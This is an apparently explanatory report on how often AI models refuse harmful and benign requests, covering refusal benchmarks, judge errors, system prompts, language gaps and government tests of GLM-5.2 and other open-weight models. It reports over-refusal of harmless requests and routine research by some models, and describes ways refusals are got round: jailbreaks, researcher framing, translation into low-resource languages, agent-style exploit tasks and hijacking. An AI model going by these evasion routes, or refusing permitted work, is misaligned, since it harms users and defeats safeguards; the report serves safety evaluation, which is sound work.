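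The awkward cases also show why anyone quoting J should say which requests it covers. The main J in the paper compares refusals of dual-use requests with refusals of benign ones, which gives scores of 0.064 for Nemotron 3 Super and 0.787 for Grok 4.20. The online leaderboard, Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, uses the control prompts instead, which gives 0.89 for Nemotron 3 Super and 0.97 for Grok 4.20. Its caption wrongly calls this version the paper's headline metric.

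DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 are at the bottom of the leaderboard, each with a J of 0.01. Since the paper was published, Applied Scientific Intelligence has added newer models, including NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which refuses 18% of the dual-use prompts. Two of the three original judges had become unavailable by then, so small differences between old and new entries may not be meaningful.

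Weidener and colleagues found no significant difference between ten American and six Asian models in how often they refused benign prompts (p = 0.393, meaning that chance alone would often produce a difference that large). The test measured only over-refusal and was too small to rule out a moderate effect of the developer's country. Mistral's was the only European model. On the control prompts, Chinese models' refusal rates ranged from 1.3% (DeepSeek V3.2) to 100% (Kimi K2.6), and American models covered the same range, so an assessor can't infer a model's refusal rate from its developer's nationality.

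### Partial help

A model can refuse few prompts and still answer many of them only in part. DeepSeek R1 refused none of the dual-use prompts, but it complied fully with only 59.1% of them. It complied partially with 36.2%, leaving out something substantial or adding caveats. Partial compliance was more common with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed model, which had a strict refusal rate of only 17.0% on these prompts but complied fully with just 16.2% and partially with 64.3%.

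Half of the 18 models the researchers class as frontier models behaved somewhat like this, refusing fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and partially helping with at least a tenth. About a third of their partial answers cited a safety concern. A yes-or-no measure has to count each partial answer as either a refusal or compliance, and either label can be wrong. Weidener and colleagues say the partial answers range from a complete protocol with a disclaimer to a redirection towards harmless information, but they have not yet graded the content to see how common each kind is.

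For now, an assessor can report a range based on whether partial answers count as compliance. For DeepSeek R1, the compliance rate on dual-use prompts is 59% if they don't count and 95% if they do. Llama 3.3 70B complied fully with 98.3%, so the choice hardly matters for that model. If the range is wide enough to change the conclusion, a specialist should read a sample of the partial answers. It would also help to ask the model for whatever it left out, as a real user would.

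### Comparisons across model families

RefusalBench covers only biology and includes just one or two models from most developers. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) cover more model families in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, though mostly with older and smaller models. They ran 21 open-weight models on their own hardware, using four English-language test sets, and collected more than 7.1 million responses. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance, and only unsafe compliance counted towards the harmful-compliance rate.

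Over-refusal and harmful compliance were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03). Models varied widely on OR-Bench, a set of borderline requests with a smaller harmful portion. Llama 3 8B complied with 0.3% of the harmful requests but refused 11.1% of the harmless ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.3% of harmless requests but complied with 29.7% of harmful ones. Qwen2.5-7B did well on both, at 0.8% and 0.2%, while Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. A developer can evidently get low harmful compliance without heavy over-refusal, and a model that often refuses isn't necessarily safe.

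Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that behaviour is more stable within a family than across families. If so, an assessor could test one Llama or Qwen model and have a fair idea of how others in its family behave. The evidence is only suggestive, because the statistical tests fell short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for harmful compliance) and the study compared only a few generations of two families.

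In the full results, rates also differ widely within the Llama family. On OR-Bench, the share of harmless requests refused fell from 11.1% in Llama 3 8B to 3.7% in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.3% in Llama 3.3 70B. Compliance with harmful requests rose across the same three models, from 0.3% to 0.5% to 4.4%. Llama 3.3 70B refuses harmless requests about as rarely as DeepSeek-R1-7B, although the paper describes Llama as a conservative family. A family's record may help evaluators decide what to test first, but it can't replace a test of the new release.

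The related claim that post-training affects refusals more than architecture or size do has better support. DeepSeek made its R1 32B model by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B further on R1's outputs, so it has the same architecture and number of parameters as Alibaba's chat version. On OR-Bench, DeepSeek's version complied with 15.7% of the harmful requests and Alibaba's with none.

Kim and Kim report a much higher rate for a Mistral model. Their September 2026 paper, which is mainly about reducing over-refusal, compares four released chat models on two standard sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with 69% of the AdvBench requests and 78% of the MaliciousInstruct requests. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 7% and 4%, Gemma 2 9B with 3% and 4%, and Qwen2.5-7B with 13% and 25%.

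The same paper suggests that Mistral could have changed this with little extra training. Kim and Kim fine-tuned the base version of Mistral 7B on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests paired with conventional refusals. The model then complied with 1% of the requests in AdvBench and none in MaliciousInstruct, but it answered only about half of the harmless requests with alarming wording. When the training answers explained the danger without a stock refusal phrase, the model answered about three-quarters of those harmless requests, and compliance with harmful ones rose only to 4% on AdvBench and 6% on MaliciousInstruct. Both versions complied more often when harmful requests were phrased adversarially rather than directly, at a rate of around 20% on one test set.

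In a larger comparison, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models as controllers of a simulated robot in a patient's room. The models were given 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. The median open-weight model violated medical ethics in 72.8% of cases, compared with 23.7% for the median proprietary model.

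That gap probably overstates what a user gains by choosing a leading open model over a closed one. The open models included some as small as 0.6 billion parameters, and the researchers found that size and release date were the main predictors of safety among open models. They also tested the closed models through the companies' own services, whose filters may have added refusals. The test is still a useful warning that many open models will carry out a harmful instruction given as a routine command.

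### Why the rankings disagree

Kim and Kim report a harmful-compliance rate of about 70% for Mistral 7B. For a Mistral 7B chat model, possibly a different version, Al Hasan and Biswas report 13.8% on OR-Bench, 2.0% on XSTest (paired safe and unsafe questions) and 0.02% on ToxiGen (hate speech about different groups). These rates can't be combined into a meaningful average.

Much of the difference comes from what counts as compliance. Kim and Kim's judge counted any attempt to provide the requested information, even an indirect one or one that followed an initial refusal. In the other study, the answer had to be harmful, so a model that corrected a hateful statement would count as safe even though it hadn't refused. Models can easily respond this way to much of ToxiGen, where almost every model has a harmful-compliance rate below 1%, including some that do badly elsewhere. It is much harder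 to give a safe answer without refusing when the request is for instructions to commit a crime, because providing the instructions is harmful.

How often a model complies also depends on the subject of the request. Llama 3.3 70B gave unsafe answers to only 0.05% of ToxiGen's toxic prompts, but it answered the control prompts in biology 74 times out of 75. Meta's safety training may have covered hate speech thoroughly and protein design hardly at all. Llama's reputation for caution also comes partly from older models such as Llama 3 8B, which refused 17.1% of ToxiGen's harmless prompts, compared with 2.0% for Llama 3.3 70B.

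Two models can even rank differently on different tests. On OR-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B complied with slightly fewer harmful requests than Llama 3.1 8B, a difference within the margin of error. In the comparison by Kim and Kim, Qwen complied about twice as often as Llama on one set of requests and six times as often on the other. An assessor should choose the tests whose requests most resemble the misuse in question, and give little weight to a general safety ranking. The assessor also needs to check separately how far refusals vary between domains and languages.

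### Judge errors and useless answers

The measured rate of harmful compliance can vary with the model used to judge the responses. Al Hasan and Biswas had two models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, judge every response. The two judges' over-refusal rates were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.99), but the correlation for harmful compliance was only 0.36. Llama 3.1 8B's harmful compliance rate on ToxiGen was 0.11% with the Meta judge and 1.12% with the Alibaba judge. The judges differed most on answers with partial disclaimers or indirect help.

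One of the authors checked 50 of the disagreements by hand and agreed with the Meta judge in 47 and the Alibaba judge in 41. Those counts add up to more than 50, so some of the author's labels must have counted as matching both judges, perhaps because only the distinction between safe and unsafe mattered. This makes the check less reassuring. Both judges were also among the models tested. Weidener and colleagues avoided that conflict in their main run by choosing judges from companies whose models weren't being tested.

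A malfunctioning judge can also distort refusal rates. In a follow-up experiment, Weidener and colleagues used a replacement judge that labelled 58% of responses unusable. Those responses turned out to be long technical answers. DeepSeek R1 with no system prompt appeared to refuse 93.3% of prompts when the researchers counted unusable responses as refusals, and 15.0% after they stopped doing so.

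Even when the judge works properly, the refusal rate depends on how a refusal is defined. The same paper counts direct refusals and unusable responses in its methods section, but direct and indirect refusals in its results. The difference is small for the panel as a whole, but DeepSeek R1's refusal rate on benign prompts is 0.4% in the main results and 11.9% in the supplement, apparently because the supplement includes unusable responses. A reviewer should ask for the full breakdown of labels before relying on a single rate.

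Judges can also overstate harm by counting a useless answer as help. Kim and Kim describe "pseudo-compliance", where a model seems to cooperate but withholds what the user wanted or offers only vague advice. They measured this on two sets of harmless requests. Human readers decided that one of their fine-tuned models had really complied with 74% of the first set and 58% of the second. The judge they used for harmful requests gave figures of 81% and 75%.

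Stricter criteria for the harmless sets brought the rates much closer to the human ones, but the lenient judge still scored the harmful sets. The rates of 69% and 78% for Mistral 7B may therefore include some useless answers. The model is still clearly far more compliant than the other three, since the same judge assessed all four. A refusal test also won't detect answers that are complete and cooperative but factually wrong. Only someone who knows the subject, or a test of whether the instructions work, can identify those errors.

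### System prompts, hosted services and compressed copies

An operator's instructions can greatly change how often a model refuses. Weidener and colleagues tested four alternatives to their usual system prompt on five models, using 36 of the test prompts. An instruction to refuse whenever in doubt raised the refusal rate of Amazon's Nova Pro from 0.6% to 86.7%, that of Mistral Large 3 from 0.6% to 35.6%, and that of DeepSeek R1 from zero to 31.1%. The refusal rates of the two Claude models, both closed, varied by less than seven percentage points across the alternatives.

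The right system prompt for a test depends on what the assessor wants to know. A company that will deploy a model with a strict prompt should test it with that prompt. For estimating the price of an unsafeguarded model, the relevant compliance rate is the one measured with a neutral prompt or none, because anyone running the weights can delete the operator's instructions.

Hosted services cause a similar problem, because the provider may filter requests before they reach the model. All of the Claude models' refusals on the control prompts came back as messages from a content filter. Weidener and colleagues therefore treat their Anthropic results as a measure of the whole service, not of the models' training. Wintermute (2026) also found that providers' filters triggered most refusals in BioSecBench-Refusal, a test of AI agents on biological research tasks, before the model began to reason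 about the task. Many of the 16 set-ups in that test refused routine research at least as often as tasks that concealed a hazard.

RefusalBench, too, tested its open-weight models through hosted services. A service's filter can add refusals but is unlikely to remove them, so the low refusal rates at the bottom of the table, such as Mistral Large 3's, probably hold for the downloaded weights as well. Kimi K2.6's refusal rate of 94.6% is harder to interpret because some of those refusals could have come from the service. An assessor should run the weights directly before concluding that the model is well safeguarded.

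Many people will run compressed copies of a model, which store each weight with fewer digits, instead of the original. Compression slightly changes a model's outputs and could make refusals more or less common. A hosting company may also serve a compressed copy, so two tests under the same model name can differ because they used different versions. The original's refusal rate is only an estimate for these copies, so the assessor should test the most popular ones separately and record exactly which file produced each result.

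## Checking refusals by domain, kind of task and language

How often a model refuses requests depends on the subject, the language, and whether the user asks a question or assigns a task. An assessor therefore can't tell from the overall refusal rate whether the model will refuse the particular request that matters. In models with light safety training, refusals can vary so much that the overall rate is a poor guide to any one subject, kind of task or language.

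### Why light safety training leaves gaps

Refusal training mainly covers requests that resemble its examples, and a developer who collects only a few examples will probably start with the obvious ones. These are single questions about well-known dangers, written in English or the developer's own language, that make the harm plain. The model can then learn to refuse any request with those features and fail to refuse harmful requests that lack them.

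Suppose a user gives a coding agent (a model that runs commands and reads the results in a loop) a program with a known flaw and asks it to show that the flaw can be exploited. Nothing in the wording is malicious. The closest examples in the model's training are programming exercises, where the developer rewarded it for finishing the job. The agent then works through dozens of steps, mostly responding to the previous command's output, and few of them contain anything that looks like a harmful request.

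A model learns chemistry or programming from text in many languages during pre-training, but its developer may have written refusals in only one or two.

A developer can cover these cases deliberately, but each new combination of subject, task and language needs its own harmful and harmless examples. Few developers publish their refusal data, so an assessor usually has to find the gaps by testing.

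### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, refuses most hacking requests of one kind and carries out every request of another. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, tested both kinds for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI staff downloaded the weights and ran them on their own servers with Z.ai's recommended settings and no added filters. They used a compressed version because Z.ai appears to serve the same one to its customers.

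In one cyber test, CAISI gave models 30 single-message requests. Many hacking tasks could equally be defensive, so CAISI stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose in each request. The requests covered planning attacks, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), sabotage and evading common defences. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and used whichever worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its responses less detailed.

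CAISI also ran GLM-5.2 as an agent on ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public test that Carnegie Mellon researchers built from real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. In each task, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI counted how many messages each model completed, up to 300, before it refused or a filter blocked it, and found that GLM-5.2 never refused.

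Ten tasks is a small sample, and a model that refused 31% of such tasks would still have a small chance of refusing none of the ten. But AISI also tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer simulated network attacks, and reported that safeguards barely interfered. A refusal rate near 31% therefore seems unlikely.

CAISI concludes that the safeguards don't fully prevent help with offensive hacking when the request isn't overtly malicious. This isn't necessarily a mistake by Z.ai, because security researchers routinely build exploits for flaws that already have a patch, and the closed models that refused such work in Mistral's test were useless for it. However, someone planning a break-in can use the same exploit and has no reason to reveal the plan when asking for it.

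GLM-5.2's refusals were weaker in biology. On a private set of sensitive questions, the model answered more often and in more detail than the US models, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI graded compliance and detail but not accuracy, so some of the detailed answers may have been wrong.

The US models in these safeguard tests had their usual classifiers switched on, while GLM-5.2 had none. The tests fairly compare what a user can get from each model, but they don't show that Z.ai did less refusal training on biology than the US companies, because some of the US models' refusals may have come from the classifiers.

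The biology result may also help explain Kimi K2.6's refusals in RefusalBench, which tested models through hosted services. There, Moonshot's model refused far more biology prompts than GLM-5, the predecessor of GLM-5.2. CAISI lists Kimi K2.6 among the models in its security and safeguard tests, which used no added filters. If the biology comparison included Kimi K2.6, the model answered more of the sensitive questions than GLM-5.2 did. The two tests used different questions, but this would strengthen the suspicion that many of Kimi K2.6's refusals in RefusalBench came from the hosting service and that a downloaded copy would not refuse those prompts.

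The finding that GLM-5.2 is more robust than other open-weight models is partly about agent hijacking, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or document that the agent reads. Resistance to hijacking protects the user from other people, but it does not stop a user who means harm.

### Why SaferAI found no refusals

GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI gave it, which seems to contradict CAISI's result. The Next Web took this finding from a TechCrunch report and doesn't say how many tasks there were, or whether SaferAI ran the weights itself or used Z.ai's service.

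The access route probably doesn't explain the difference. CAISI ran the weights without a hosted service's filters and still found more refusals than SaferAI. A different system prompt could explain some of it, given how much an operator's instructions changed refusal rates in RefusalBench.

The wording and type of task are a better explanation, at least for hacking. In CAISI's tests, the same copy of GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious questions but none of the exploit-building tasks. If SaferAI's cyber tasks resembled the exploit-building ones, its result is unsurprising.

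In biology, the explanation is more tentative. CAISI asked sensitive questions, while SaferAI used dual-use tasks, which a legitimate researcher might also need to do. If GLM-5.2 refuses about 9% of dual-use tasks, as GLM-5 did in RefusalBench, it would refuse none of a set of ten about 39% of the time. So both groups could be right, but an assessor would need SaferAI's task list to be sure.

An assessor could better settle the question by keeping the technical content of a request the same and changing only its stated purpose and the form of the task. The assessor could pose it as an openly malicious question, a neutral question and a job for an agent. Any difference in refusals would then come from the framing.

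Kimi K3 also attempted offensive cyber tasks it was given. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes no results for openly malicious questions, so it is unclear whether the model refuses those as GLM-5.2 does.

According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said it had taken more safety measures with its next model, GLM-5.3. The company said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. People who download the model get the training but not those systems.

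Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and never worked on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which is a reason to want the result repeated elsewhere. The figures measure how often attempts to get around refusals succeeded, so an assessor can't compare them directly with the share of plain requests that GLM-5.2 answered.

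### Refusals by category of harm

Even well-known models refuse requests on some subjects far more often than on others. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts in 14 categories to 16 open and closed models. The models did not carry out the request in 77% of cases. This rate was 95% for violent crimes and 92% for sex-related crimes, but only 47% for specialised advice, which includes medical, legal and financial questions.

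The low refusal rate for specialised advice is less alarming than it looks, because a medical question can be worth answering even if a bad answer would be risky. Few people, by contrast, have a good reason to ask for help with a violent crime. The assessor should therefore read the prompts in a category before treating a low refusal rate as a gap.

The most and least compliant models in this study were both open-weight. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode on, complied with 38% of the prompts, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B complied with 8%. These totals don't show the differences between categories, but a breakdown for a single model would be based on very little data. The researchers started with ten prompts per category and added 60 more across the set. In a category with only ten prompts, one answer changes a model's rate by ten percentage points.

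The categories may also make the models look safer than they are. Li and colleagues took them from Llama Guard 3, a classifier that Meta built to screen conversations. These categories cover harms that a large developer has already thought about, and developers have probably collected refusals for many of those harms. Some kinds of misuse, such as choosing targets for an attack, might not fit any category.

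### Antisemitic content and terrorism

Organisations that work on a specific harm tend to write prompts that general safety tests leave out. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, ran ten prompts ten times each on 17 open models. According to ADL's *The Safety Divide*, the models gave harmful answers 68% of the time to a prompt about untraceable guns and silencers. The rate was 44% for a request to locate synagogues and nearby gun shops in one city, and 14% for a request to argue that the Holocaust didn't happen.

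Light refusal training can miss requests like the one for locations. A list of synagogues and a list of gun shops are each harmless alone, so a model has to recognize what the two could be used for together, and the request may contain no violent word to prompt a refusal. Most of the addresses were wrong in the Gemma 3 answer that ADL examined, so the 44% overstates how useful Google's model would have been to an attacker.

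No open model refused a prompt about an antisemitic conspiracy theory. This result is harder to interpret, because a model can answer such a prompt well by explaining why the theory is false. ADL says that models can safely answer some of its questions if they avoid spreading hatred and redirect the user.

ADL's scoring makes the overall ranking of models less reliable than the results for individual prompts. ADL searched the answers for refusal phrases, evasive phrases such as "for educational purposes only", and words associated with harm, such as "weapon" or "racist", then combined the three rates into a weighted score. An answer that condemns racism could contain one of the harm-related words, though ADL says human reviewers checked for context.

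A model can also get a high weighted score by refusing everything. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 0.99 because it refused nearly every prompt, and ADL left it out of most of the results. Among the remaining open models, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored highest, with 84 out of 100, and Gemma 3 scored lowest, with 57. Gemma 3's low score is surprising because its predecessor, Gemma 2, rarely complied with harmful requests in Kim and Kim's tests. The difference may come from the scoring or a change between versions, or Google's training may have covered ADL's subjects less well.

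Tests on terrorism prompts give clearer evidence of the effect of framing. Tech Against Terrorism (2026), a counter-terrorism organisation, launched a benchmark of AI models in July. In the pilot, the organisation graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, to prompts about 26 kinds of terrorist misuse. Each prompt was a single question with no jailbreak or follow-up.

The testers wrote each request in three versions: one with an openly harmful purpose, one with no stated purpose, and one as a question from a researcher. Models complied with 17% of the openly harmful versions and 42% of the researcher versions, even though the technical content was the same. The tests of GLM-5.2 lack this comparison. The difference supports the view that many models refuse because of what users say about themselves.

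Two of the 27 models were altered copies with their refusals removed, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. An assessment of models as their developers released them has to exclude these two. If every model contributed the same number of responses, and the altered copies complied equally often with each version, the compliance rates for the other 25 models would be about 11% and 38%. Their overall rate of full refusal would be about 61%, compared with 57% for all 27.

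Refusals also depended on the kind of help requested. Models refused about 80% of prompts about explosives, but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about avoiding detection, planning with agents and running operations autonomously. Developers have good reason to concentrate on explosives, but a person planning an attack would need both kinds of help. In the pilot, 15% of all responses opened with a warning or refusal but then supplied the content. A test that searches only for refusal phrases would count many of these as refusals.

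### Comparisons across languages

Researchers showed in 2023 that safety training in English didn't fully carry over to other languages. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) describes two early studies. Yong and colleagues got past the safeguards of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading closed model, by translating harmful requests into low-resource languages, which have relatively little text available for training. Deng and colleagues found that models were more likely to give harmful answers in such languages.

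Recent tests of the gap between English and other languages give more mixed results. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which reports a joint exercise by government AI institutes, found that safeguards in other languages were usually only slightly weaker than in English. The size of the gap depended on the type of harm, and protection was weakest against jailbreaks and strongest against violations of intellectual property. When models refused, they generally gave reasons or suggested an ethical alternative in most languages, so they had learned more than a stock English phrase.

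A small average gap between languages can hide a large one in a particular model. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often seven open models gave harmful responses, averaged over a group of low-resource languages. The rates ranged from 1.2% to 37.2%, with Llama 3.1 8B at 18.5%. Kim and Kim had found that the same model complied with 4% to 7% of harmful requests in English. The two studies used different requests and judges, so their results suggest a gap but can't measure it.

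*SomaliBench Eval* has a cleaner design for an assessor checking one language. It sends open-weight models harmful requests in English and Somali and compares the refusals, without using jailbreaks or searching for wording that avoids a refusal. An automated judge sorts each response into one of three classes, and an author who speaks Somali natively checks a sample. If the translations are good, a difference between one model's refusals in English and Somali should come from the language.

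The check by a native speaker is important because the judge is also a language model and may understand Somali no better than the model it is grading. In the government exercise, human annotators overruled the automated judge wherever they disagreed with it. The exercise found automated judging promising for a first pass but still in need of human oversight, especially for subtle harms.

The choice of test languages should depend on who might use the model and which languages its developer probably used in safety training. For a Chinese model, that means testing in Chinese as well as English. Its refusals of hacking requests could be stronger in Chinese or no better than in English, and testing only in English can't show which.

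### Missing refusals and weak answers

A model that doesn't refuse in Somali may still give useless answers because its Somali is too poor, especially if the model is small. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* also graded the correctness of answers from 1 to 5. The instruction-tuned Llama 8B scored 4.48 in English, 3.58 in German and an average of 2.67 in low-resource languages. The 70B version fell much less, from 4.80 in English to 4.01 in low-resource languages.

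Removing the refusals didn't fix the small model's poor command of low-resource languages. The altered 8B model scored 4.67 in English but 2.05 in low-resource languages, where the altered 70B model scored 4.15. A missing refusal in a low-resource language is a bigger concern in the large model because its answer is more likely to be right.

A model's poor command of a language can distort its refusal rate in either direction. A garbled answer may contain enough relevant words for a judge to count it as harmful compliance. If the model misunderstands the request and talks about something else, the judge may count that as a refusal, even though the model might have fully answered a clearer version of the request.

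*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) makes a similar criticism of tests that ask models to write freely in languages they handle badly, because such tests confuse safety failures with grammatical ones. It instead gives the model fixed answers and calculates which one the model gives the higher probability. The model doesn't have to write anything, so its poor grammar can't affect the result. This works well for studying what a model prefers, but an assessor of misuse also needs to know what a user would receive, which requires a written answer.

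Weak language skills don't seem to fully explain why models fail to refuse harmful requests. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues that models can represent a request as harmful even when they fail to refuse it. If this is right, a model may understand a harmful request in a low-resource language well enough to answer it, and lack only the learned step from recognising harm to refusing.

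When a model answers harmful requests, an assessor can test whether it can give real help by also asking harmless questions of similar difficulty in the same language. If the model answers these correctly, its harmful answers may be useful too. If it gets them wrong, its harmful answers are probably poor as well. The assessor should then record that the model failed to refuse but gave little help, and repeat the test when a more capable version comes out.

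If a capable model refuses fewer harmful requests in a widely translated language, people who don't speak it can exploit the gap too. They can translate a request into that language and translate the answer back, as long as the answer is good enough to still be useful after translation.

### A matrix for GLM-5.2

The results for GLM-5.2 are easier to use when the assessor breaks them down by domain, kind of task and language. Neither CAISI nor SaferAI states which language it tested in, but both presumably used English.

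| Domain | Kind of task | Result, presumably in English | Chinese | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Question with a stated malicious purpose | Refused most of 30 (CAISI) | No result | No result |
| Hacking | The same questions with a public jailbreak | Still refused most (CAISI) | No result | No result |
| Hacking | Building exploits as an agent | Refused none of 10 (CAISI) | No result | No result |
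| Hacking | Offensive tasks | Refused none (SaferAI, in The Next Web) | No result | No result |
| Biology | Sensitive question | Answered more often than US models, less often than other Chinese models (CAISI) | No result | No result |
| Biology | Dual-use task | Refused none (SaferAI, in The Next Web) | No result | No result |

Combining even two of these rows gives a misleading average, because the result depends on how many tests of each kind were run. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 malicious questions, which means at least 16, and none of the ten exploit-building tasks. Its overall refusal rate was therefore between 40% and 75%. If CAISI had run 100 exploit-building tasks and the model had again refused none, the rate would have been between 12% and 23%.

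The average refusal rate also doesn't describe what either kind of user will encounter. Someone who announces a plan to attack a company will usually get a refusal, while someone who supplies a flawed program and asks for an exploit will get the model's best attempt. An assessor estimating the price of an unsafeguarded model for exploit development should use the second result, because that user doesn't need to spend anything on removing refusals.

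A determined user can choose the wording, the form of the task and the language, so the relevant figure for a given kind of misuse is the lowest refusal rate among the approaches that produce useful help, even if the model refuses consistently when asked in other ways. An average might be more appropriate for opportunistic users who ask once and give up, but only if the assessor weights each refusal rate by how often such people phrase their requests that way.

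In a safety report on six leading models, Ma (2026) found that measured safety also depends on whether a model is working with text or images. If a model accepts images, the assessor would need to add image-based requests to the matrix.

Filling every blank would be expensive, and some matter much more than others. In English, GLM-5.2 builds exploits without refusing, so testing that task in Chinese or Somali can't reveal a lower refusal rate. The malicious hacking questions are a better place to start, because the model refuses most of them in English and may answer more of them in other languages. The sensitive biology questions should come next, with a specialist to check whether the answers are correct.

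## Comparing what weakly safeguarded models can do

A model that never refuses can replace a tampered one only if it is good enough for the task. Someone who needs a working exploit gains nothing from a compliant model that can't write one, and would do better to remove the safeguards from a stronger model.

A fairly modest model may be enough for some kinds of misuse. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that no single hard task holds back most of the criminal economy, and that a privately run agent with GLM-5.2's abilities could transform much of cybercrime by helping with many tasks at once. A criminal who needs that sort of help has little reason to tamper with a better model's safeguards. GLM-5.2 would mostly fail at exploiting a modern browser, which requires a much more capable model.

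### How to measure capability lag

Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Testers measure it by running open and closed models on the same tasks, finding the closed model that scored closest to the open one, and comparing their release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored about the same on hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so its lag was four months.

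The result depends on which dates the testers use. Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Nobody could tamper with the model or run it privately until the weights were out, so estimates of misuse should use the later date.

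A lag measured at release also grows until a better open model appears. And the number of months doesn't show how much weaker the open model is, because closed models sometimes improve suddenly. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which both appeared in April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. GLM-5.2 came out two months later and was far less capable than the best closed models, even though its lag was only four months.

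Matching models on one test is simple, but a broader comparison has to combine tests of different difficulty. CAISI does this with a method based on item response theory, which examiners use to compare candidates who sat different papers. Each model gets an ability score and each task a difficulty. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten, so in its simplest form the relationship is:

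odds of solving a task = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points stronger has a 91% chance. By this method, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and Opus 4.6 in hacking. It was therefore about six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking.

Easy tests can hide how far one model lags behind another. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that most leading models now answer correctly, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91.4% and Mythos Preview at 92.9%. On CAISI's private test of translating software from one programming language to another, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%. The research group Epoch AI describes the same problem in early comparisons of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, where scores on many tests were close to the maximum and hid how much better Mythos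 Preview was at developing exploits.

A model may also have seen the answers to public tests during training. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI, using its private test, found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

### AISI's study of July 2026

The UK's AISI has published the clearest measurement of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. It compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models it had tested earlier. AISI thought each of the two might be the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

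One part of the study used 70 short tasks in areas such as finding and exploiting software flaws, reverse engineering, attacking websites and breaking cryptography. AISI had rated the tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 needed roughly one to three years of security experience, 19 needed three to ten years, and eight needed more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) per attempt.

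At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

The other part tested whether a model could carry out a long attack without help. AISI's experts built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines on four connected subnetworks. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens on the attack. AISI ran each model ten times and averaged how far it got.

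GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new.

AISI summarises these results as a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it measured for open models released between January and September 2025. That range fits GLM-5.2 well but understates the lag of DeepSeek V4-Pro on the simulated network, which must have been more than seven months. The two models are therefore not interchangeable for an assessor who expects misuse to require a long unsupervised attack.

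AISI gives the network results less weight than the short-task results because it has only a few such simulations, although the others gave broadly similar results. When a model stalls, it isn't clear whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. Someone directing the attack could help with the second problem, so a model that fails alone might still be useful to a person with some skill.

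The simulated networks have no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model's progress there overstates what it could do against a well-defended company. But AISI's method could understate the open models' ability, because its testers didn't try to improve the models' results with special prompts or tools. A misuser can spend weeks doing that, or train the model further.

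Assessors can't project the shorter lag forward as a trend. AISI points out that the open models had caught up with closed models from before the April jump, which doesn't show how soon an open model would repeat that jump.

### Kimi K3

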